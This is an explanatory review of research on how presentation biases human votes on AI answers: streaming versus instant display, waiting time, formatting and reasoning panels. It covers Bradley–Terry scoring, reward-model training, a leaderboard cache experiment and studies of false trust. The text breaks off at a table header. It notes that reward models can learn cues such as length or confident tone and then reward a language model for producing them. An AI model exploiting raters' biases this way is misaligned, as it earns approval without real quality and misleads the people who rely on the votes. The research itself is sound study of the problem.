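# How presentation biases human ratings of AI answers

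## What a preference vote measures and how it trains a model

Preference data show which of two or more AI answers a person judged better, or what scores that person gave them. Developers use the data to rank models on public leaderboards and to train reward models, which score new answers automatically so that a language model can learn without a person judging every attempt. The people who judge the answers, called raters, include anonymous website visitors and paid annotators who work from written instructions.

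Raters encounter an answer's content together with its presentation, which includes how fast the text appears, whether it has bullet points, how confident it sounds, and sometimes the voice or robot that delivers it. A presentation effect is a change in how raters judge an answer that comes from these features while the substance stays the same. These effects matter to anyone who relies on a leaderboard. They may matter more in training, because a reward model can reproduce its raters' habits when it scores answers that no person compared.

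### How people vote

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs one of the most widely cited public leaderboards. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it collects votes. A visitor types any question and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and can keep chatting with both models until a winner emerges. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and a keyword filter removes conversations in which a name slipped out. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes. The designers asked for comparisons instead of scores because they could not hold so many people to one grading standard. Two visitors who would score the same answer 7 and 9 out of 10 can still each say which of two answers they prefer.

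Paid annotation works similarly but has more structure. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human votes, describes a five-point scale from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie, so annotators must choose. Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. Anthropic's early work, for example, used the eight-point scale but kept only which answer won. Chat products also collect votes from ordinary users, by showing two answers at once or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Lambert notes that researchers have not studied well how small changes in these interfaces affect what people do. He gives the example that users may think a model is less intelligent when it replies too fast, even though they want their answer sooner.

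A vote is a relative judgment, so a wrong answer can win if the other answer is worse or merely looks worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may reward a false answer for sounding confident.

### From votes to scores

The standard way to turn pairwise votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each competitor has a score $s$, and the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a win:

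$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)} = s_A - s_B$$

The left side is the log-odds that A wins, which is zero when the two are evenly matched. A score gap of 1 means A wins 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so leaderboards can choose a convenient center, often 1,000. They then set the scale so that a 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds. On that scale, a 100-point lead means 64% of the votes. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this conversion for its leaderboard of chat models trained by AI agents, and it counts a tie as half a win for each side. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of the French government's leaderboard Compar:IA, drops ties and keeps only decisive votes,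 which pick a single answer.

Chiang and colleagues cite older statistical results showing that the fitted scores still have valid error bars even if people don't vote according to this formula, as long as the analyst computes the error bars in a suitably robust way. These error bars measure only sampling error, which is how much the scores would change with a new batch of the same kind of votes. A leaderboard can therefore have very narrow error bars around scores that partly reflect formatting.

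### From votes to a reward model

A leaderboard gives each model one score, whereas a reward model scores each answer, including answers that no rater has seen. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the language model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human votes released by NVIDIA, builds reward models this way from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

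Training goes through the recorded pairs one after another. For each pair the reward model scores the winner, $r_w$, and the loser, $r_l$, and an optimizer adjusts the model to reduce the penalty

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a score that now depends on the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and stresses that the result is a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

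Lambert describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect votes and train the reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write answers and train it to favor the kinds that score well. The objective usually includes a term that limits how far this training moves the language model from its starting point. A simpler way to use a reward model is to sample many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. Some newer reward models write a short critique before they give a score.

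All of these take the text of the prompt and the answer as input. That input does not include how long the rater waited or the voice that read the answer aloud.

### When presentation enters the vote

To see what a presentation effect does to a vote, split the Bradley–Terry score into two parts:

$$\text{log-odds that } A \text{ wins} = [q(A) - q(B)] + \gamma\,[z(A) - z(B)]$$

Here $q$ is the substance of an answer, $z$ is a presentation cue (1 if present and 0 if absent, or an amount such as the number of bold phrases), and $\gamma$ is the weight raters give the cue. Huang and colleagues fit an equation of this form, using answer length, headers, list items and bold text as cues. Leaderboard operators call the technique style control, and Arena has applied it by default since May 2025.

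If two answers have equal substance and one has a cue with $\gamma = 0.5$, the log-odds in its favor are 0.5 and it wins 62% of the votes. The same cue can also reverse a result. An answer that would win 60% of votes on substance alone wins only about 48% if only its rival has the cue.

Collecting more votes does not remove the bias. With 100 votes on the two equal answers, the 95% interval for the first one's share runs from about 53% to 72%. With 10,000 votes, it narrows to about 61% to 63%, still centered on 62% and far from the 50% that would reflect equal substance.

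Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that systematic errors in human votes may not average out at scale, although some practitioners expect inconsistencies to do so. In one dataset of harm ratings, the annotators who contradicted themselves more often also rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. When one annotator rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, though this figure rests on only three pairs of prompts. These figures come from ratings of prompts, not of answers in different presentations, so they support the general point about systematic error but do not give a value for $\gamma$. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*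 (2026) reports supporting evidence from simulated robot tasks, where standard reward models soon stop improving as comparisons accumulate because the extra data reinforce their reliance on spurious features.

The direct way to measure $\gamma$ is a same-content test, in which raters judge the same answer under different presentations. If raters compare the two versions with each other, $q(A) - q(B)$ is zero, so the log-odds that they prefer the version with the cue equal $\gamma$. But seeing the same text twice would often strike raters as strange. Instead, different raters can compare the answer with the same second answer, some with the cue on the first answer and some without it. Subtracting the log-odds without the cue from the log-odds with it cancels the quality of both answers and again leaves $\gamma$.

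### Why ordinary votes mix the two

Outside such a test, cues and substance tend to occur together. For example, a thorough answer is usually long. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical dataset in which the longer answer wins 80% of the time. A reward model could reach 80% accuracy on that dataset by always picking the longer answer.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved that ordinary reward model training cannot always tell which of two causal diagrams is true. In both diagrams, the vote depends on how well an answer meets the needs of the prompt. In one, it also depends on an artifact, meaning a feature such as length or bold type that has nothing to do with the prompt. The proof uses an extreme case in which quality and the artifact are perfectly correlated. If $z = q$ in the equation above, then $q + \gamma z$ equals $(1+\gamma)q$, so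 raters who also respond to the artifact vote exactly like raters who respond to quality alone, but a little more strongly.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation is enough to harm a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They took a dataset that scored each answer for truthfulness and instruction following, and generated artificial votes with a fixed rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters. Then they trained reward models on samples that varied in how strongly the two qualities were correlated, and tested each model on new pairs of answers.

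| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, correlation reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column barely changes, so a developer who checks a reward model only against more votes of the same kind would see almost nothing wrong, even at a correlation of 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63. Neither quality in this experiment is a presentation cue, but the same problem arises with length and completeness, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give as another example of features that usually occur together.

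They also describe a second way for votes to mislead, using the vocabulary of medical trials. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment a rater receives, and the vote is the outcome. A developer wants to know how the rater would have voted on some other pair. Past votes can show this if, among other conditions, there is no confounder, a hidden factor that influences both which treatment people receive and how they respond to it. Such factors are easy to find when raters write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask specialized questions, so they receive answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their votes may wrongly predict that jargon appeals to other people too.

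Waiting time has the same problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *Worth the Wait?* that difficult questions draw long answers, which take longer to write, so a plain correlation between waiting and satisfaction reveals little about the effect of the wait itself. Question difficulty is a confounder. Random assignment removes it, which is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call controlled, randomized collection the gold standard. A same-content test that assigns presentations at random is an experiment of this type. Other researchers try to repair the reward model instead. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) present training methods meant to separate what should drive a score from artifacts of the answer.

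The equation uses a single $\gamma$, which gives a cue the same weight for every question, but the true weight probably varies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that people want conciseness more in a summary than in creative writing. An estimate of $\gamma$ is therefore an average over the questions that raters happened to ask.

### Cues in the text and cues outside it

Whether a reward model learns a presentation effect depends on where the cue is. Some cues are in the text, such as an emoji, a list, or a hedge like "I'm not sure, but". For these, $z$ is a function of the text, so the reward model can represent $q + \gamma z$ directly. Training pushes it toward this sum because the sum predicts the votes. A language model trained against those scores is then rewarded for producing more of the cue.

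Other cues leave no trace in the written answer. Suppose that one answer filled the screen at once while the other unfolded slowly. For such a cue, split $z$ into the part that the words predict and a remainder:

$$z = m(\text{text}) + e$$

The first term, $m$, is the average value of the cue among answers with that text, and $e$ averages out to zero for any given text. Put this into the vote equation:

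$$\text{log-odds} = [q(A)-q(B)] + \gamma\,[m(A)-m(B)] + \gamma\,[e(A)-e(B)]$$

A text-only reward model can learn the first two terms. Suppose that 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are shown with the cue, and that $\gamma$ is 0.5 as before. A long answer then wins about 57% of the votes against a short answer of equal substance. The reward model has no access to the cue, so it learns to favor length as a proxy for it.

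The third term behaves roughly like noise. If a coin flip decides whether each answer has the cue, the text doesn't predict the cue and $m$ is the same for every text. No style of writing gains an advantage, and answers of equal substance still split the vote evenly. The only harm is that real differences look smaller. An answer that leads by 1.0 on substance should win 73.1% of votes. With random cues of strength 0.5 it wins 72.6%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.97. With random cues of strength 2 it wins 67%, and the gap shrinks to 0.71, so the developer needs more votes to detect the same difference.

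Unlike a reward model, a basic Bradley–Terry leaderboard ignores the text of answers and gives each model a single score. If a share $p$ of a model's answers have the cue, its score is roughly its average substance plus $\gamma p$, whether the cue is an emoji or a fast server. The $\gamma p$ term cancels when $p$ is the same for every model. If one model always has the cue and its rivals never do, $\gamma = 0.5$ adds about 87 points to its lead on the usual Elo scale. A cue that is only noise to a reward model can therefore still affect which model ranks higher, provided it appears more often with some models than with others.

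### The text or the service

Chen and colleagues, who compared identical answers in two forms of delivery on Compar:IA, say that whether a presentation effect is an error depends on what the leaderboard is for. Delivery is a confound that the operator should remove if the leaderboard is meant to measure the text a model writes, but it belongs in the score if the aim is to measure the service a user experiences. Someone choosing a chatbot has good reason to care how it feels to use.

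If the service is the target, as in the second reading, slowness should count against a model, but a pairwise vote can miss it. When both answers are equally slow, $z(A) - z(B)$ is zero, so the wait drops out of the equation even though the user sat through it. Chen and colleagues therefore want operators to report follow-up rates (how often users ask another question) alongside the votes.

Bias is harder to separate from quality when the cue is in the text. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a longer answer may win because it is more complete, so adjusting for length can remove quality along with bias. They warn against treating an adjusted score as a measure of pure skill and recommend that leaderboards publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Tone raises the same difficulty. In one of Lambert's examples, a person panicking about a presentation the next day gets either a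 blunt reply or a warm one. The warmth is arguably part of the help for that user, even though it is also style.

The appeal to the user's experience is weak when the vote rewards a confident tone in a wrong answer. A reader who votes for headings because they make an answer easier to search would presumably stand by that vote on reflection, but a reader who mistook confidence for knowledge would not. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly distinguish judgments that shift because people weigh legitimate considerations differently in different contexts from judgments that follow features a model should not learn, such as surface wording or the order of presentation.

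Whether votes should judge the text alone or also its delivery depends on how they will be used, too. A ranking of finished products can reasonably include their speed. The case for judging only the text is stronger when the votes train a language model, because the model controls its words but not the server or the screen. Any reward for fast delivery can therefore only reinforce whatever words happened to accompany it.

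## The same answer written out on screen or shown at once

Chatbots usually stream their answers, so the words appear on screen as the model produces them. An operator who has stored an answer can instead show it all at once. The words and formatting are the same either way, so the pace is a cue outside the text. Psychologists studied similar cues long before chatbots, and their results give reasons to expect that streaming could either raise or lower ratings.

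### Effort, speed and perceived quality

People often judge the quality of a thing by how much work they believe went into it. Justin Kruger and colleagues called this the effort heuristic in 2004. In one experiment, they told people that a poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on a poem. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In a second experiment, people tended to prefer whichever of two paintings had supposedly taken longer. A third used pictures of medieval armor, and the stated hours mattered more when the picture was blurry, which made the armor's quality harder to judge.

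The evidence for this habit is mixed. *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the first two experiments, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. They reproduced the result for the paintings, but for the poem they found no support in their first attempt and mixed results in their second. People's inferences from effort also depend on their beliefs about the task. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted people to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent, and found that the conclusions people drew from information about effort were very easy to change.

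In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, which are closer to a chatbot. Some users waited while the site displayed its work, such as a list of the airlines it was searching, and others got identical results at once. Users sometimes preferred the site that made them wait. They believed it had made an effort for them, so they felt they owed it something in return.

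Chen and colleagues note two findings from these experiments that matter for chatbots. First, users did not value the service more when it actually searched more sites. Second, when Buell and Norton showed the same work over waits of 10 to 60 seconds, users valued the service more with the display at every wait length, but tended to value it less as the wait grew.

Research on statistical forecasts found the opposite effect of speed. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven experiments with 1,928 people. In one, participants imagined that they were sales officers, received forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm, and were told how long each had taken. On a seven-point scale, they rated a colleague's slow forecasts as more accurate than fast ones (an average of 4.85 versus 3.34), but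 rated an algorithm's slow forecasts as slightly less accurate than fast ones (4.69 versus 4.91).

People still preferred fast algorithms when correct choices earned them money. In the last experiment, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for real football matches, each labeled with a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. Each person then chose three predictions and earned a small bonus for every one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of the choices.

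Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference between people and algorithms to how hard the task seems for each. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but 81% of those asked thought forecasting was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Perceived effort was associated with perceived accuracy for the person but not for the algorithm. In two further experiments, the researchers told participants whether a forecast was easy or difficult. When it was difficult, participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate than fast ones, on average across human and algorithmic forecasts.

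It is hard to predict from this what will happen with chatbots, because users may think some questions are easy for a model and others hard. The participants also read about a delay instead of sitting through one. And a forecast is a single number or result, so they had no answer to watch being written out.

### Waiting for the first word

Lambert's suggestion that users may think less of a model that replies too fast has some experimental support. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 American adults three tasks to do with a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some people had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend. The assistant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word, and each person had the same delay throughout. During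 the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor, with no message that the model was thinking. The text then appeared at 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for everyone.

Afterwards, the participants rated the assistant on seven-point scales. Those who had waited 2 seconds rated its answers 5.76 on average for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, but the ratings at 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The delay had no detectable effect on ratings of trust (group averages ranged from 5.80 to 6.19), clarity, relevance, understanding of the task or whether the answers met expectations.

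These effects are small, and Tan and colleagues tested for them in seven ratings. After a standard correction for seven tests, the result for thoughtfulness would be right at the threshold of significance and the result for usefulness would fall well short of it. The null result for trust is not strong evidence that delay has no effect on trust, since a small change could easily go undetected with 80 people per delay.

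The participants' comments fit the effort heuristic. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% said the AI was thinking or processing. About 45% said the delay made little or no difference to them, and 14% suspected a technical fault. One person who waited 20 seconds wondered if the internet connection had dropped.

People in this study wrote their own prompts and got their own answers, so the content was not strictly the same. Random assignment made the answers comparable only on average. Each person also saw only one assistant, so we can't tell from the ratings how many more votes an answer would get against a rival because of a pause.

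### How a cache became an experiment

A much larger effect appeared by accident on Compar:IA, the leaderboard run by the French Ministry of Culture. As on Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and neither answer appears until both models have started to write. The site's designers expected faster answers to do better because they might seem more fluent or reliable. Chen and colleagues found a way to test this using the site's code and public data.

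In March 2026 the platform began storing the first answer in each conversation to save money. When a visitor asked a question that one of the two models had already answered, the server chose at random whether to request a new answer from that model or replay a stored one, picked at random from up to five. The server made this choice separately for each model, so a visitor could get zero, one or two replays. The new question had to match the earlier one exactly, apart from capitalization and surrounding spaces, and stored answers expired after 48 hours without use.

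The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary answers. Their code cut a longer text into about 15 pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each, which should have taken around three seconds. But the server waited for both answers together, and whenever the other model produced text, it cut short the replay's current pause. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same set of prompts. Visitors saw one column fill almost at once while the other was usually still growing. The developers fixed the fault in October 2026, after the period the researchers studied.

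This works as an experiment only if the draw was random in practice. The public data show which answers were replays but not which others could have been, so the researchers inferred eligibility from the logs. They counted an answer as eligible if the same model had already answered the same opening prompt and someone had used that model and prompt together in the previous 48 hours. This gave 11,699 eligible answers between 16 March and 18 May 2026, of which 65% were replays.

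They then compared replayed and fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt. The two groups were nearly identical in visitors, times of day and positions on the screen. Replayed answers were 1.3% longer in characters, which is too little to matter here. Of the replays, 93% matched an earlier fresh answer word for word, and the rest probably came from conversations missing from the public data.

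Without this restriction, the groups were less alike. For example, replays came from somewhat smaller models on average, because some models and prompts had more replays than others. Those differences would confound a simple count of wins and losses.

### How many votes a replay lost

The main estimate uses 1,005 decisive votes. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

$$P(A\text{ wins}) = \text{baseline} + \beta\,(R_A - R_B)$$

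where $R$ is 1 for a replay and 0 for a fresh answer. The baseline can differ by prompt, by pair of models, and by week and eligibility. If both answers are replays, or neither is, the second term is zero. Otherwise $\beta$ is the change in an answer's chance of winning when it is the replay.

Chen and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at −25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4, so the 95% interval runs from about −34 to −17. An answer that otherwise had an even chance of winning would win about one vote in four if it appeared all at once beside an answer still being written out. The raw votes are consistent with this estimate, as replayed answers won 22% of the 474 decisive votes against fresh ones.

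None of the obvious alternatives to a bias toward streaming explains this result well. A stored answer might be out of date, for instance if someone asks for today's date, but dropping all such prompts still leaves an estimate of −24.7 points. Replays might have changed who voted, but visitors were equally likely to vote with and without them. Ties were less common when only one answer was a replay, and counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives a smaller but still large penalty of 15.9 points.

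Every stored answer had first been written out on screen for an earlier visitor, so visitors often voted on the same text under both forms of delivery. For 265 texts, the data include decisive votes under both. With each text weighted equally, these texts won an average of 57% of their votes when written out on screen and 29% when shown at once.

This comparison uses identical texts, but their delivery was not fully random. A text had to appear fresh before the server could replay it, so replays came later, typically by about an hour, which is a short time for opinions about a text to change. For 44 of the texts, every appearance was eligible for the random draw, and their penalty was 28.2 points, though with a wide margin of error. The identical-text comparison and the lottery have different weaknesses but give nearly the same result, which is a good reason to believe both.

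Chen and colleagues do not convert these shares into leaderboard points. A rough conversion is easy if one assumes that the text faced equally strong opponents in both cases. The opponents' scores then cancel, and the difference in log-odds is

$$\log\frac{0.57}{0.43}-\log\frac{0.29}{0.71}\approx 0.28-(-0.90)\approx 1.2$$

On the usual Elo scale, one unit of log-odds is about 174 points, so this is about 200 points. A model with a 200-point lead normally wins 76% of its votes. The assumption about opponents looks reasonable because adjusting for the other model and the length of its answer barely changed the researchers' estimate. If the answers were otherwise equal, the 22% win rate of replays against fresh answers gives a similar figure, about 220 points.

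Replays made up only about 7% of first answers on Compar:IA in the period, so the 200-point figure does not mean that any model lost that much. The effect on rankings depends on how unevenly replays were spread across models. By the previous section's leaderboard formula, a model with 10 percentage points more replays than its rivals would lose around 20 points, which could still change the order of two closely matched models.

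### Calling the same words incorrect

Visitors to Compar:IA can explain a vote by attaching labels to it. When the same text appeared as a replay, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The lottery gave similar differences. These changes are large given that voters seldom used the labels and called only about 6% of answers incorrect.

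How quickly a statement appears does not affect whether it is correct. The labels show that a complaint about substance can come from something other than substance, and a developer who used them to count factual errors would get different counts for the same text. The labels do not prove that visitors came to doubt particular facts, because they are optional and voters choose them together with the vote. Someone who already prefers the other answer may pick whatever reason seems to fit.

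Visitors voted by comparing two answers, so the replay might have lost only because it looked odd beside an answer that was still being written. Visitors could also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, and some conversations had two replays. The table shows how the rates changed in each situation, compared with conversations where both answers were fresh.

| Answer and its neighbor | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
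|---|---|---|
| Fresh beside fresh (actual rate) | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Replay beside fresh | −3.0 points | +2.1 points |
| Replay beside replay | −1.4 points | +0.9 points |
| Fresh beside replay | −1.0 points | +0.3 points |

Replays did worse even when no answer on the screen was still being written out. The penalty was roughly half as large as it was beside a fresh answer, so the contrast between the columns probably accounts for a good part of the effect in votes. The estimate of half is imprecise because only 409 of the eligible answers received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The changes for a fresh answer beside a replay are small enough to be chance.

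The two-replay conversations also give an example of a handicap that doesn't affect the vote because both answers share it. Both answers drew fewer thumbs-up than fresh ones did, but the vote split almost evenly, with the answer on the left winning 49% of decisive votes.

### Slow answers that still unfold

If people reward visible work, they might also reward an answer that takes longer to write. Chen and colleagues tested this with a second dataset of 324,029 Compar:IA conversations from February 2025 to May 2026, in which both answers were newly generated. The median answer took 20 seconds to write.

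To separate the wait from the length of the answer, the researchers worked out how long each model usually took in a given month to write an answer of a given length, with a given amount of reasoning text. They defined an answer's slowness as how far it exceeded that time. But some kinds of text may be slower to produce than others of equal length, so the researchers also used congestion. If a model was unusually slow for everyone else on a certain day, a new visitor's answer was likely to be slow too, for reasons unrelated to that visitor's question.

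This method assumes that a busy server affects the vote only through the wait, but that assumption is imperfect. On congested days, answers were no shorter but contained somewhat less reasoning text, and a blocked server can also slow the rest of the website.

Slower answers did not gain votes. Using only the delays from congestion, doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A plain comparison that did not use congestion gave a change very close to zero. Some alternative versions of the analysis suggested a small penalty for slowness, and slower answers also drew slightly more thumbs-down. Slowness may therefore hurt an answer slightly, but it is unlikely to help much. This also counts against the idea that the replays lost because voters favor whichever answer finishes last.

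Waiting had a clearer effect on what people did next. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered this rate by about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop came from very slow answers. After adjusting for length and other differences, the follow-up rate hardly changed across the fastest 80% of conversations, even though typical waits in that group ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the rate was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

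Visitors to a comparison site know they are testing models, and they may be more patient than ordinary users or less interested in a long conversation. The researchers therefore used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the project record what they wrote. They talked to one model at a time and cast no votes. The analysis covers about 4.4 million replies from April 2023 to July 2025.

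The method was similar, except that the researchers compared models used in the same hour. Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. When congestion slowed replies, this share fell by about 1.8 percentage points for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the wait (the multiple is slightly larger for very short waits). Unlike on Compar:IA, most of the drop occurred between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest tenth, perhaps because WildChat replies were much quicker, with a median of 6 seconds.

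The WildChat result draws on many replies, but it is less general than it looks because it comes mainly from later messages in a conversation and from GPT-3.5, an old model. For GPT-4 and newer models, the congestion estimate was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. Users may also stop writing because the last answer solved their problem, not because they are unhappy.

### Why the laboratory and the website differ

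Tan and colleagues found that people thought more highly of answers that came after a longer pause, while voters on Compar:IA did not favor slower answers. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the delays affected different parts of the wait. Tan and colleagues varied only the time before the first word, and the text then appeared at a fixed pace. On Compar:IA, congestion lengthened the total time until the last word, including the time taken to write out the answer.

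The design of Compar:IA also makes the laboratory effect hard to see. Both answers appear together once both models have started, so a slow start by one model delays both. A pause before the first word can't make one answer look more thoughtful than the other if the visitor can't tell which model caused it.

The measures also differ, since an answer can seem more thoughtful without becoming the one a person would choose. The gain in thoughtfulness was a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and it did not grow between 9 and 20 seconds. Many of the answers on Compar:IA took longer than that to write, so the extra seconds from congestion may have come too late to make them seem any more thoughtful.

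The replays also changed whether visitors saw the answer unfold at all. This is close to what Buell and Norton found with their travel and dating sites, where showing the work helped but extra time did not. It is harder to reconcile with the work on statistical forecasts, which suggests that speed should have made an answer look more accurate if users thought answering was easy for chatbots, as most people assumed about forecasting tools, and that slow streaming should have won votes if they thought the task was hard. However, Efendić and colleagues described waits to their participants in words or seconds, and watching an answer fill the screen may prompt a different judgment from reading its response time.

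### Inferred effort or easier reading

There are two main explanations for why the replays lost. One is the effort heuristic: text that appears all at once looks like a stock reply or as if little work went into it. The other is that people may skim a block that arrives whole and miss part of it, while text that unfolds at a comfortable pace may hold their attention.

Other research gives some support to the second idea. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2025), who showed people the same texts at different speeds and found a small difference in how good they seemed, though they had expected none. People gave the highest ratings at a pace slightly faster than average reading, which they also found the most comfortable. Jin and Gong (2026) found that users were more willing to accept AI answers that appeared word by word than line by line, because they felt more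 immersed. This advantage was weaker when users needed to understand the content, which doesn't quite fit the reading explanation.

The replay data cannot settle the question, because both explanations predict that a replay loses and that extra seconds on a streaming answer gain nothing. If the penalty comes from reading, it should almost vanish for very short answers, since a reader can hardly get lost in a single line. The estimated penalty was 19 points for pairs averaging under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500. That pattern would fit the reading explanation, but the 19-point estimate rests on 188 votes, and its margin of error runs from about zero to nearly 40 points. A separate test found no clear, steady trend with length.

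The type of question also limits how far the result generalizes. A prompt could enter the lottery only if someone had recently typed exactly the same thing, and the ten most common prompts supplied 62% of eligible answers. Many were school exercises or simple questions of fact. The votes were spread more evenly across prompts, and removing the prompt with the most votes changed the estimate only from −25.8 to −24.3 points, so no single question accounts for the effect. But it is unclear whether people with unusual or demanding questions would react as strongly. Compar:IA's visitors are also mostly French speakers, many of them students.

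The data are even less informative about speeds in between. The replays took a fraction of a second, and the congestion study covered answers that were slower than normal. Many chatbots can now stream much faster than anyone reads without showing the whole text at once. Applying a 200-point penalty to such a model just because it is fast would be a mistake.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the explanations. Every reader would get the same answer over the same total time, either at a readable pace or mostly in a burst at the end. Half would learn in advance that software sets the pace and that the pace has nothing to do with the work the model did. If the penalty for the burst shrinks for those readers, while they find the text just as comfortable to read, then it probably comes from assumptions about effort. If the penalty stays the same, difficulty reading the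 burst is the better explanation. Readers would also estimate the chance that a specific claim in the answer is correct before judging the answer overall, which would show whether an instant answer makes people doubt the facts.

The result would affect whether an operator should slow down the replay of stored answers. If a readable pace helps people take in more of the text, the delay serves them. If it only makes the model seem to be working hard, the operator would be adding the delay to win approval for work the model did not do.

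## Answers shown with their reasoning

Many chatbots write out some reasoning before they answer, and some interfaces show it in a panel above the answer. The panel may contain the full reasoning trace (the text the model produced while working on the problem) or only a summary. Raters who see the panel may judge the answer more favorably. This could partly be the effort heuristic, since the panel makes work visible. But reasoning, unlike a wait, can also contain evidence about whether the answer is right. A reader who follows a calculation and finds no mistake has good reason to be more confident in the result.

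A same-content test is harder to interpret when answers are shown with their reasoning. Visitors to Compar:IA who marked down answers that appeared all at once had learned nothing new about the text. Raters who prefer an answer when they can see its reasoning may be biased, or they may be better informed. To tell which, researchers need answers already known to be right or wrong. Information should lead raters to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while persuasion leads them to accept more of both.

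A "thinking" panel can improve ratings even if it contains almost no evidence. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 Americans to describe personal problems to a chatbot. About two thirds of them saw a panel for five seconds before the reply. It stated only the chatbot's aims, such as being supportive or relying on expert knowledge. The researchers used the same prompt to generate the replies in every group. People who saw the expertise panel gave the chatbot an average of 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 for people who saw no panel. The supportive panel raised ratings of warmth, but neither panel detectably changed ratings of competence.

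The panels also added a five-second wait, which may account for some of the difference. But both panels lasted equally long, and people rated the chatbot as more emotionally responsive after the supportive one, so the wording itself had some effect.

### An experiment with known right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested reasoning that does contain evidence. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not easily solve the problem, because people who know the answer don't need the explanation. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam.

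The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning trace is available. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four drawn at random. Participants earned a base payment of $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly, so they had a reason to read carefully.

The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw the full trace, and a third saw a summary of it. The last two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. One got an argument that the answer was correct, and the other got arguments for and against it.

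Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of answers judged correct that are in fact wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

| What people saw | Judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
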